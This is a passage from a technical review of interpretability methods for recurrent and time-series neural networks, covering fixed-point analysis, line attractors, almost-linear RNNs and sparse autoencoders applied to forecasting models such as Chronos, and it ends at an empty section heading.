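Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), presents response characterisation as one of two approaches. The other is to design recurrent networks that are easier to understand, and most of the group's later work has taken that approach.

An early example, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), appeared in the same month as the LSTM paper. It examined a small circuit, based on a worm's nervous system, while the circuit parked a rover. It measured how each neuron's activity related to that of the neurons controlling the motors, and found, for example, that two neurons were active during left turns. The complete circuit was running, so its connections stayed in place, and the neurons' roles could be named after the rover's visible movements.

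In *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues built networks from simple first-order units similar to the rainfall unit. Learned gates vary the units' time constants, so a unit can respond quickly when its input changes and integrate slowly during stable periods (*Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, 2026). A single settling time would therefore describe such a unit poorly.

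In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used these units to steer a car. Their controller has only 19 neurons and 253 connections, and they could plot every neuron's activity and time constant during a drive. The AIhub news article *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The claim covers the 19 neurons but not the convolutional network in front of them, which turns each camera image into 32 numbers. People can also see the road and the steering, so this success does not show whether they could interpret the neurons if the inputs came from unlabelled sensors.

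In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2022) returned to the naming problem. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from known facts about the robot, such as the angle and speed of a joint. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez had used trees in the same way, but with characters instead of physical quantities. In a simulated running robot, one neuron followed the phases of the stride and another became active when the robot was about to trip.

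Wang and colleagues also measured how exclusively each behaviour was tied to one neuron. On the running task, a neural circuit policy scored 0.216 and an LSTM scored 0.145. On a driving task, they scored 0.390 and 0.195 respectively. The researchers list as limitations that people had to choose in advance which quantities would describe the robot, and that each tree uses data from only a single moment, so it can't express a rule about the recent past.

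Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compared several recurrent designs with 19 neurons each on a simulated one-kilometre drive. They scored interpretability by the correlation between each neuron's activity and the path of the road, ignoring the sign, and did not use test signals. The liquid design that did best in winter scenes averaged 0.766 there and 0.645 in summer scenes. The lowest average for any design was 0.315.

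For this score, Farsang and Grosu used the network's own steering output to represent the path of the road, so a network whose neurons all copied the steering command would get a perfect score. Such a network would be easy to describe, but we would learn nothing from its neurons about how it arrived at the command.

Liquid models have grown far too large for anyone to inspect each neuron. *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for slow numerical equation solvers, which had held back scaling. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, the liquid-inspired LFM2 models now have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. In the AIhub article, Hasani said the interpretability of the 19-neuron controller was impossible for larger deep learning models.

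Response characterisation has had little follow-up. Wang and colleagues cite it without using its measures, and no direct re-test appears to have come out since 2025. The code is public, but in early 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed its last change as 6 September 2018, the day the repository was created. The findings on ablation and network size therefore still rest on the original experiments.

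Researchers still use artificial inputs in other ways. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts for pairs of artificial histories, which tests a whole model rather than a single unit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) examines networks that learn from many synthetic data sets how to make predictions from examples. It feeds them sine waves with known frequencies and random phases, and mixtures of two waves. It then averages the networks' internal activity over all 250 points of each signal and trains probes on the result. Because the researchers generated the waves, they had exact values for training and checking the probes and didn't have to interpret real recordings.

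## Can the network's dynamics be described without naming its inputs?

When Hasani and colleagues isolated single units to apply their test signals, they removed any memory that depends on connections between units. Researchers can instead study the whole network as a dynamical system and work out where its hidden state moves, where it settles and how fast it gets there. They can calculate all of this from the update equation, even if the input channels have no names.

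### Finding the states where a network comes to rest

Write F for one complete update, so that h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t). A fixed point is a hidden state that F leaves unchanged while the input stays at a constant value x*. Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013 that researchers find such points numerically and study the network around them. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, did this by minimising the average squared change per unit:

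```
q(h) = (1/N) × sum over the N units of (h − F(h, x*))²
```

The search starts from hidden states that the network visited on real data and adjusts them by gradient descent on q, with the weights fixed. For an LSTM, a fixed point also requires the cell state to stay unchanged from one time step to the next.

If x millimetres of rain fall every day, the rainfall unit settles at the fixed point c = x, because 0.9x + 0.1x = x. Without rain, the fixed point is zero.

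In practice, the search also accepts states that move very slowly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues counted any state with q below 10^-8 as a fixed point. For the rainfall unit without rain, this threshold accepts only values within 0.001 of zero. For a unit that keeps 0.999 of its value at each step, the same threshold accepts anything within 0.1 of zero, although most of those values are still drifting. These slow states matter because a network can use them as memory.

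### Reading eigenvalues as time constants

Close to a fixed point, a linear equation approximates the update:

```
Δh_t ≈ J Δh_(t-1) + K Δx_t
```

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point and Δx is the difference between the actual input and x*. The matrix J describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit at the next step, and K describes the effect of a small change in each input. Along certain directions, J only rescales the displacement, by a factor λ called an eigenvalue. The time constant follows from it:

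```
time constant = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

For the rainfall unit, J is the single number 0.9, so the time constant is about 9.5 steps.

| Eigenvalue | What happens to a small displacement | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at each step | 1.4 steps |
| 0.9 | Shrinks by a tenth at each step | 9.5 steps |
| 0.999 | Shrinks by a thousandth at each step | About 1,000 steps |
| 1.1 | Grows by a tenth at each step | 10.5 steps, for growth |
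| A complex pair of size 1 | Circles without shrinking | Infinite |

The last row describes the pair of units from the previous section that copy each other's values. Their eigenvalues show the four-step cycle that tests of single units miss.

A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) explains that saddles can mark the border between regions that lead to different stable points.

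The linear approximation also shows what becomes of an input after k steps:

```
effect of x after k steps = sum over directions a of  λ_a^k × (ℓ_a · K x) × r_a
```

ℓ_a · K x measures how strongly the input excites direction a, λ_a^k is the fraction that remains after k steps, and r_a is the direction in which the hidden state moves. For the rainfall unit, the sum has one term, 0.9^k × 0.1x. With 10 mm of rain on day 1 and k = 5, the term equals 0.59, the amount of the day 6 memory that came from day 1.

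The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear equation matches the network's qualitative behaviour near a fixed point, provided no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Long memories need eigenvalues very close to 1, so the guarantee is weakest for the directions researchers most want to understand. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo acknowledge this problem in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) but report that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

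### A line in networks trained on reviews

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on three sets of reviews, and used an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as their main example. That network's activity looked inscrutable when plotted one unit at a time.

The hidden state as a whole moved in a much simpler way. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of its variance. In an untrained LSTM, the same reviews produced states spread over many more directions, so training had caused the simplification.

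The search found about 500 fixed points along a curved line. The exact number matters little, because a longer search would probably have found more points on the same line. Without input, the state quickly moved to the line and stopped. The state can therefore rest anywhere on the line, which is called a line attractor. The line pointed in the same direction as the output weights, so the state's position on it determines the prediction.

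At each fixed point, the slowest direction ran along the line and had a time constant of up to about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words). The next two had time constants of about 100. The average review had about 175 words. Over that length, 84 percent of an input's effect remains if the time constant is 1,000, and 17 percent remains if it is 100. So only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end.

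The linear description predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10 percent. When the researchers ran it for many steps, the errors accumulated, and it diverged from the LSTM and classified reviews much less accurately. They concluded that the LSTM mostly counts positive and negative words, but they could not replace the LSTM with a single linear model derived from it.

### Which steps needed language?

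| Step | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Find the main directions of the hidden states | The network and its data |
| Find the fixed points | The network and a neutral input |
| Compute the time constants | The network |
| Compare the line with the output weights | The network |
| Name the line "sentiment" | Review labels and words of known positive or negative value |

For the last step, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words and computed how far each would push the state along the slowest direction. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it. They sorted the words with a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and ignores word order, so nobody had to judge the words by hand. But the classifier needed words that recur across many reviews, and readers accept the direction's name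 because "amazing" and "horrible" fall on the sides they expect.

Researchers could have named the line from the output alone. It is aligned with the weights that produce the positive or negative prediction, so "predicted sentiment" fits even without a list of words. They can do the same for models trained on measurements, and call a similar line in a river model "predicted flow". A hydrologist would learn very little from that name, because it repeats what the model outputs without identifying whether snow, soil water or recent rain moved the state there.

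In a follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for what the line does not explain. Shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 percent, so the network used word order, which plain counting ignores. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they computed how much it changed the network's response to the next word, measured by the change in K. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These words push the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps. During that time, the network processes other words differently, so "bad" after "not" has a more positive effect.

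The two main directions of the hidden states did not contain these movements, so a researcher who kept only the directions with the most variance would have missed how the network handles negation. Even if the kept directions explain 90 percent of the variance, that figure does not measure how much of the computation they capture.

Here too, researchers used a calculation to select the inputs, then read them to decide what to call them. The calculation also selected "two" and "poisoning", which do not obviously modify other words. For a network that takes measurements, a researcher would have to replace the list of 10,000 words with a grid of possible measurements. Ten levels for each of five weather channels would give 100,000 artificial days, which a computer could test. The researcher might find that the network responds differently after cold, wet days, but that description depends on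 knowing which channel is temperature.

The arrangement of fixed points can also vary between networks that do the same job. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as finding a film. Earlier work on text classification suggested that a network with N classes tracks evidence in N − 1 dimensions, which would be six here. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues instead found an unexpected set of fixed points, and the numbers of stable points and saddles depended on the type of network and its settings. A description of the dynamics may therefore reflect those choices as well as the task.

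### What is a neutral input for a river?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the input at zero, which was almost identical to the average of all the word vectors. Using the average instead did not change their results. Most words in a review have little to do with sentiment, so a neutral input is fairly normal for the network.

Choosing a constant input is harder when the inputs are measurements. In rescaled weather data, zero is each channel's average. Holding the input at zero therefore means light rain every day at a temperature between winter and summer, which no river basin experiences. A researcher could instead choose a dry summer day or a snowy winter day, but each choice gives different fixed points.

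The rainfall unit's fixed point equals the current day's rain. In the six-day example, the fixed point jumps to 20 on day 5, when the memory holds 2.66, and returns to 0 on day 6, when the memory holds 2.39. Changing weather moves the fixed point faster than the memory can follow, so the fixed point indicates which value the memory is moving toward but not its current value.

In an LSTM, the time constants can change with the input too. The unit from the previous section, whose forget gate varied between 0.5 and 0.99, has a time constant of 1.4 steps when its input is 1 and 99.5 steps when its input is 0, so each time constant describes the unit only for that input.

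A fixed point may also lie far from any state the network reaches. Suppose a snow unit has a forget gate of 0.999 and adds 0.05 to its store on every cold, snowy day. Its fixed point is 50, where daily gains and losses balance. After a winter of 150 such days, the unit holds only about 7. Its time constant of 1,000 days still correctly indicates that the snow stays until the weather changes, but the store would approach 50 only if the winter continued indefinitely.

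Electricity demand or river flow may also follow a regular yearly cycle, in which case the natural object to study is the loop that the hidden state traces each year. Multiplying the matrices J for all 365 days gives the share of a disturbance that remains after a full cycle, so the linear method still works as long as one year resembles the next.

### Switching between linear approximations

Smith and colleagues tried to solve two other problems. When a network has many fixed points, it is unclear which one to use for a given hidden state, and the errors of the linear approximation accumulate. They trained a second system alongside the recurrent network, with its own state a_t:

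```
e_t       = E(a_(t-1))
a_t − e_t = J(e_t) (a_(t-1) − e_t) + K(e_t) (x_t − x*)
```

E is a small neural network that picks a nearby expansion point e_t from the current state. J and K are the recurrent network's own matrices, computed at that point. Training requires both systems to perform the task, their states to stay close together, and the expansion points to be nearly fixed points of the recurrent network. The resulting system follows a linear rule at each step, and that rule can change as the state moves.

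In one test, a GRU with 100 units had to remember the latest value, positive or negative, on each of three input lines. The trained system used eight fixed points, one for each combination of values. It followed the GRU through whole trials with much less error than the standard method, which diverged unless it was given the correct previous state at every step.

The improvement came partly from changing the network. A GRU trained in the ordinary way had a different arrangement of fixed points from the jointly trained one, and when Smith and colleagues continued training it with the joint method, its fixed points changed to the new arrangement. Joint training did not change the fixed points much on their other two tests. Still, anyone who used it to explain a flood model already in use would risk explaining a slightly different model.

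One of those tests used recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, across 2,296 trials and 108 conditions. The system used the same linear rule at every step of every trial. Its four main frequencies of rotation closely matched those from a separate method for finding rotations in neural data. Smith and colleagues could describe the dynamics without knowing what any single neuron stood for, although they knew that the monkey was reaching.

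The method still needs a reference input x*, for which they used zero or a constant signal that indicated the task. Zero suited their integration test, where the inputs were random noise centred on zero. The equation also treats each input's immediate effect as linear. For the memory test, they recoded the inputs so that the network would not need to respond to them nonlinearly. Weather fits this assumption less well, because the same precipitation builds up snow at −5 degrees and runs off at 10. E could switch to a new linear rule only after the weather had changed the state.

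### From a path to a list of states

A simpler approach is to plot the path of the hidden state and look at its shape. Smith, Smith and colleagues do this in *Visualising State Space Representations of LSTM Networks*, a notebook from the University of the West of England. They argue that research on interpreting LSTMs has paid little attention to methods that apply beyond one field, such as language. They reduce the LSTM's states to two main directions and colour each point by the current value or by its position in the wave. Their examples are a square wave with 16 samples per cycle, a signal that alternates between kinds of wave, and hourly water use on a university campus.

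Eight consecutive samples of the square wave are identical, but a network that predicts the next jump has to be in a different state at each of them. Colouring the states by their position in the cycle makes them distinguishable, and a label such as "third sample after the rise" makes sense even if nobody knows what the wave measures. For water use, the colours could show the hour of the day. But the researcher has to know or guess the cycle before choosing the colours, and a plot of two directions can leave out important movements, as it did with "not".

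To get a description that is easier to write down, researchers can group the states and record how the network moves between groups. The result is a finite automaton, a diagram of a few states with rules such as "from state 2, the letter c leads to state 4". Giles and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks as early as 1992. At a conference in December 2024, Gupta, Qureshi and Longo, in *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM*, presented a version for single-channel time series:

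1. Convert each series to letters with SAX, using three, five or seven letters.
2. Train an LSTM to classify the letter sequences.
3. Sort its hidden states into k clusters, which become the automaton's states.
4. For each cluster and letter, find the cluster that most often comes next and make this the rule.
5. Mark the clusters in which sequences most often end, and use them to read off the class.

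They tested it on 1,096 days of Italian electricity demand, with 24 readings per day. The LSTM had to classify each day as belonging to the colder or warmer half of the year, and the best LSTMs were right on 96.36 percent of test days. The automata shown in the paper have four or six states, few enough to understand at a glance.

However, each automaton's predictions matched its LSTM's on only 47.6 to 58.5 percent of the days. Gupta and colleagues call the best result high fidelity, but with only two classes, random guessing would match the LSTM half the time. If they used 15 percent of the data for this check, as their description implies, the best automaton matched the LSTM on 96 of 164 days, compared with an expected 82 for random guessing. A diagram that matches the LSTM so rarely does not explain its decisions, however clear it looks. The clusters may combine hidden states that lead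 to different predictions, and keeping only the most common transition discards the exceptions.

### Networks built from a few linear rules

Clustering draws approximate borders between states. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues designed a recurrent network whose borders are exact. In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), they use the update

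```
z_t = A z_(t-1) + W φ(z_(t-1)) + b
```

where z is the hidden state. The function φ replaces negative values with zero in the last P units and leaves all the other units unchanged. Each of the P units is therefore either on or off, and once we know which ones are on, the update is exactly linear. With P = 2 there are four patterns, each with its own linear rule and its own region of hidden states. The pattern serves as a symbol, so a run of the network produces a string of symbols.

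Finding fixed points no longer requires a search, because each region has a linear equation to solve. For example, the rule z → 0.5z + 1 has its fixed point at 2. If this rule applies only to negative z, a state that starts at −4 moves to −1 and then to 0.5, where another region's rule applies. The fixed point at 2 determines which way the state moves under the first rule, even though the state never reaches it under that rule.

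Brenner and colleagues also proved that the symbols preserve the type of behaviour. If the string ends in one endlessly repeated symbol, the network settles at a fixed point. A repeating block of symbols corresponds to a cycle, and a string that never becomes periodic corresponds to irregular motion. The proofs assume that the hidden state stays bounded and that no region has an eigenvalue with absolute value exactly 1.

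| Data | Units with on/off switching | Regions used | What the regions correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler system | 1 | 2 | A flat spiral, and a half-turn out of its plane |
| Lorenz system | 2 | 3 | Two lobes, and the saddle between them |
| Electrocardiogram | 2 | 3 | Rising activity, falling activity and the Q wave |
| Brain scans during tasks | 2 | 4 | Often the stages of the experiment |

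The Rössler and Lorenz systems are simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until the future becomes unpredictable. Mathematicians had already built minimal descriptions of them by hand, and the networks learned closely matching ones from data alone. For the electrocardiogram, small differences grew at a rate of 1.96 per second in the network, compared with 2.19 in the data.

The names for the heartbeat regions came from cardiology, and those for the brain scans came from the experiment. The Q wave, for example, is a small dip just before the main spike, when the wall between the lower chambers activates. For the brain scans, Brenner and colleagues trained the network together with a decoder for the task stages, which reached an average accuracy of 0.78. The training did not force the stages to line up with the regions, so the alignment is a real result, but the researchers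 had supplied the stage names from the start. They also had to reset part of the network's state to the recorded data every seven steps to keep it in time with the experiment.

Almost-linear networks generate the series without outside input, which avoids the problem of choosing a neutral input. That works for a heartbeat, but a river responds to the weather. The method also replaces a model instead of explaining it. A hydrologist could train an almost-linear network on the same river data as an existing LSTM, but the new network's regions would not show how the LSTM makes its forecasts.

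Later work has used these networks to study operations as well as states. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) reports identifying gating, rule-based integration, and temporary responses that depend on memory within mostly linear dynamics. These terms apply whatever the inputs measure, so an engineer could say that a network integrates "sensor 14" without knowing what the sensor is. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists other properties that can be described without naming the inputs, including the time spent in each region, the rate of switching, and the stability of each linear rule.

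### How few symbols are enough?

The number of fixed points sets a lower limit on the number of symbols. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, note that each linear rule normally has only one fixed point, so a network that reproduces five fixed points must use at least five regions. Two switching units allow only four patterns, so the network needs at least three.

Training a network that small often fails even when a solution exists. Tamura and Tanaka first train a larger network with ten switching units, then make some of those units linear, which merges neighbouring regions. They reject any merger that would combine two regions with separate fixed points, and retrain the smaller network with the larger one as its teacher. The table compares how often each approach produced a successful minimal model across 30 starting points per task. The Chua and Dadras systems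 are simulated chaotic systems.

| Task | Trained directly | Reduced from a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 5 fixed points | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 7 fixed points | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 9 fixed points | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system, 5 fixed points | 0% | 15% |
| Memory for 2 bits | 48% | 92% |
| Memory for 3 bits | 29% | 78% |

In the memory tasks, brief input pulses set each memory to +1 or −1. The input is zero between pulses, so these tasks have a neutral input, which most measurements lack. The stable fixed points correspond to stored values, and pulses move the network from one to another through regions that contain saddles.

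The low success rates for the Dadras system and the largest Chua system suggest that small symbol sets will be hard to obtain for complicated data. A model with the correct number of fixed points may also still misplace them. In the retrained Dadras models, only 22 percent of the fixed points were in the right place, although the larger networks had already missed some of them.

### Could the symbols serve as a vocabulary?

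Like words, the symbols of an almost-linear network are finite in number, can recur exactly and have clear boundaries, but they initially have no shared meaning. A symbol changes when the network switches to a different rule, whereas a SAX letter can change only at the end of a fixed-length frame.

People can agree on what the symbols mean only if different training runs produce the same ones. Brenner and colleagues trained 20 minimal networks on each of the Lorenz and Rössler systems. For each system, the regions covered almost the same parts of the motion in every run, and the diagrams of transitions between symbols were identical. In ordinary piecewise-linear networks, where every unit can switch, the regions varied strongly between runs. For the heartbeat data, the main features were consistent across successful runs.

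A model with few regions also leaves out detail. The two-region model of the Rössler system captures its overall structure but not its exact shape. A network with ten switching units reproduces the shape almost perfectly but uses 45 regions. Four of these cover 80 percent of the data, so someone could learn those first and treat the rest as rare cases.

None of these studies tested whether people can use the symbols. Gupta and colleagues leave trials with experts to future work, and Brenner and colleagues matched the heartbeat regions to physiology themselves. A stronger test would show cardiologists several heartbeat segments for each symbol, without the researchers' labels, and check whether they independently choose similar labels.

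For a machine with unnamed sensors, no expert could supply names in this way, but an engineer could still compare the symbols with a maintenance log. If symbol 3 appears before most bearing failures and rarely at other times, the engineer could label it "bearing about to fail" without identifying the sensor behind it. The engineer would have to check this label on later failures, because with 45 symbols and a short log, one symbol could easily precede a few failures by chance.

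## Do sparse autoencoders carry over from language models to time series?

An almost-linear network has a ready set of symbols, but a researcher has to train it from scratch. A sparse autoencoder can extract a vocabulary from an existing network. It is a second network that represents the first one's internal activity using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have used the method mostly on language models, where they name a feature by reading the text that activates it. Since late 2025, several groups have tried it on models of weather, electricity data and hospital patients, and have had to find other ways to name the features.

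### Separating quantities that share units

Suppose again that unit 1 stores snow plus recent rain, and unit 2 stores recent rain alone. A probe can recover the snow, but only if someone has measured it. A sparse autoencoder gets no such measurements. It relies on the fact that snow and recent rain often occur separately:

| Day | Snow | Recent rain | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry winter day | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
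| Wet summer day | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rain on snow | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

On a plot of unit 1 against unit 2, days with only snow lie along the direction (1, 0), and days with only rain lie along (1, 1). An autoencoder limited to one or two entries per day does best by learning these two directions. It then represents the state for rain on snow as 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (7, 2).

In a common version, the calculation is:

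```
z = TopK(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)      activations of the learned features
ĥ = W_dec z + b                      reconstruction of h
```

Here h is the network's internal activity, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Other versions penalise large activations instead of fixing k.

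Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain this design in *Position* by noting that a large body of text covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains very few. That may be less true of measurements. A river basin always has some soil moisture, so a learned feature for it would always be active. The autoencoder might instead split soil moisture into separate features for dry, damp and saturated soil, and a researcher could mistake one continuous quantity for three.

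### How language models supply the names

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, too many for people to read through. Peng and colleagues describe how researchers automate the work by showing a language model some passages where a learned feature is strongly active and others where it is not, then asking what the first group has in common. To score the answer, the researchers have a language model mark which passages in a set contain the proposed concept, and compare its marks with the feature's actual activations.

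Interpreting these features depends on the reader's knowledge as much as it did when people coloured text by hand. The passages that activate one learned feature, labelled "Byzantine Empire", include one about the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, one in French about the "empire d'Orient" and one in Spanish about an eastern Roman emperor. They share almost no words, but a reader who knows some history can see the connection.

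Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results on text. In one evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used the learned features detected known concepts no better than classifiers that used the language model's own activity. This is unsurprising, because an imperfect reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. Peng and colleagues argue that the method is more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Researchers studying river models need to do that, since Lees and colleagues suspect that their LSTM's advantage comes from something other than the soil moisture and snow that probes can already find.

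In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether networks need untangling at all, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in image and language models directly. This is a working hypothesis, and early studies of LSTMs trained on text found few interpretable units. Even if it held for forecasting LSTMs, researchers would still have to label what each unit represents.

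A newer method produces whole sentences instead of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a vector of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The pair is scored on how accurately the vector is rebuilt. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. He also reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

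The same tool would be hard to build for a river model. Both language models in the pair start as copies of the model under study, so they can already write and process its internal activity. A copy of a flood-forecasting LSTM can't write, because it outputs only river flows. A separate language model would first have to learn which words match the LSTM's activity, and someone would have to supply correct examples.

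### Labels from artificial trends and cycles

In place of readable text, researchers can use artificial series whose properties they already know. Mishra did this with Chronos, the forecasting model that sorts readings into bins. The version in the study is a Transformer with 710 million parameters. Mishra trained sparse autoencoders at six points inside it, each with 8,192 learned features, of which 64 could be active at once.

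Mishra then generated series with trends, seasonal cycles, sudden shifts in level, changing frequencies and changing amounts of noise. He labeled each learned feature with the property that correlated best with its activation, or "unknown" if no correlation was high enough. Only 8,462 of the 49,152 features, or 17.2 percent, got a label other than "unknown".

The share varied widely between layers. The table covers the encoder, the half of Chronos that reads the past values. The last two columns show how much forecast error rose when Mishra removed one learned feature at a time, 64 in each layer. The error is measured by a score for forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes.

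| Encoder layer | Labelled | Active | Median rise in error | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 23.3% | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Final | 59.8% | 54.0% | 2.98 | 11.65 |

In each layer, the share of learned features with a label is close to the share that were active at all. Mishra does not report how many of the unlabelled features were inactive, but the match suggests that many were. If so, the 17.2 percent figure understates how well the labelling worked, because most of the active features may have received a label.

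However, the labels are very broad. There are only ten, so each common label covers hundreds of learned features. In the middle encoder layer, 1,024 learned features are labeled as responding to an upward shift in level, and fewer than ten to a downward shift. There is no obvious reason for a forecasting model to have a hundred times as many features for rises as for falls. Some of these features may respond to something else that accompanied upward shifts in the artificial data, such as a high level. Mishra describes the labels as heuristic and did not check them on real series.

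### When every ablation makes the forecast worse

In each ablation, Mishra set one learned feature to zero, reconstructed the layer's activity without it and ran the rest of Chronos on the result. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that Chronos uses the information in every learned feature tested.

Results from the final encoder layer give a reason to doubt this. In a larger run on that layer, Mishra removed 200 learned features one at a time. Each removal raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when Mishra removed increasing numbers of them together, up to all 200, the error barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature really lowered the error by 2.37, removing all 200 should have clearly raised it.

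A likely explanation is that the autoencoder itself caused the damage. The reported rise in error has two parts:

```
rise = (error with the autoencoder, nothing removed − error without it)
     + (error after removal − error with the autoencoder, nothing removed)
```

The first part is the error added by replacing the layer's real activity with an imperfect reconstruction, and it is the same for every learned feature in the layer. If this added error is about 2.37 and removing a single feature adds almost nothing more, both of Mishra's results follow. Chronos would then have an error of about 1.22 without the autoencoder, and the test of joint removals would start near 3.59 because it already includes the reconstruction error. This is an inference, because Mishra did not report a run with the autoencoder in place and nothing removed. Mishra measured the rise from the "original" error, which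 apparently came from a run without the autoencoder.

In a smaller run on the same layer, removing 64 learned features together lowered the error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that some of these features help Chronos on its varied training data but not on the test data. That could explain the improvement, but not why 200 different removals all raised the error by the same amount.

Measurements in the other layers may include a similar added error, so even though all 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, we can't conclude that all 392 learned features matter. Differences within a layer are more trustworthy because the added error cancels out. In the middle encoder layer, the most damaging removal raised the error about 30 times as much as the median removal did, and removing 64 features together raised it from 2.61 to 25.32. Chronos seems to rely heavily on some of what the autoencoder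 found there. The evidence comes from one group of data sets, and most of the runs used only 256 stretches of data with four sample forecasts each.

According to Mishra, only Kalnāre and colleagues (2025) had previously applied any mechanistic analysis to a time-series Transformer, a small custom classifier. Mishra concludes that such methods "transfer effectively" to large forecasting models. The ablations support this for splitting a layer into parts and finding the influential ones, but much less for the names given to those parts.

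### Separate dictionaries for separate channels

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may use the same learned feature for different patterns in different channels. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, try to prevent this by giving each channel a small private dictionary alongside a large shared one:

```
ĥ = D_shared z_shared + D_c z_private + b
```

The index c is the channel that h came from. The shared dictionary can hold patterns that recur across channels, while the private dictionary covers patterns specific to one channel. The design suits forecasters such as PatchTST, which turns each patch of each channel into a separate vector.

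A continuity term also discourages learned features from flickering on and off while the data hardly change:

```
penalty = average of w × (sum of |change in z| between neighbouring patches)
w = exp(−d² / 2)
```

Here d measures how much the raw readings differ between the two patches. For identical patches, w is 1 and any change in the learned features is penalized in full. If d is 2, w falls to about 0.14, so the learned features can change with little penalty when the signal does. TSAE's learned features changed less often than those of four other sparse autoencoders, but this seems to be due mostly to the private dictionaries. On one data set, the rate of change rose from 0.086 to 0.091 without the continuity term and to 0.145 without the private dictionaries.

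Liu and Xie also checked how well each autoencoder preserved the forecasts when its reconstruction replaced the real activity. On three data sets of readings from electrical power transformers, TSAE's error was 4.3 to 26.4 percent lower than that of the next-best method. But only TSAE had extra training that rewarded it for preserving forecasts, and Liu and Xie did not report results without that training. The smallest improvement, an error of 5.10 against 5.33, is also within the variation between runs. On DLinear, a different kind of forecaster, TSAE's error was 7.91, higher than an older autoencoder's 6.88.

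Liu and Xie's ablations avoid the problem in the Chronos study by comparing each result with the autoencoder's reconstruction. To name the learned features, they calculated properties of the raw readings such as slope, volatility and curvature. In one data set, they found two shared features that tracked the steepness of the slope, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. Across the three data sets, removing shared features that matched a property changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing others that were about equally active but matched it less well. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on one data set but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two.

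Researchers can name a feature "steep slope" without knowing what a channel measures, because the name applies equally well to oil temperature and to an unlabelled sensor. For the same reason, an engineer can't tell from the name whether the equipment is overheating or just working harder.

A more faithful autoencoder does not necessarily learn more meaningful features. On one of the data sets, the method that preserved the forecasts worst, with an error of 4.79 against TSAE's 2.70, had the strongest correlation with the calculated properties, 0.75 against 0.57. Liu and Xie warn that gains in fidelity and stability "require independent semantic validation", a more cautious position than Mishra's claim of effective transfer. Their test protocol, TSEVAL, therefore scores fidelity, coherence across contexts, agreement with measured properties and effect on the forecast separately. It also checks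 whether changing a learned feature has the same effect as a similar change made directly to the hidden activity, and whether the learned features provide any information that an importance map does not.

### Names from patient records and weather maps

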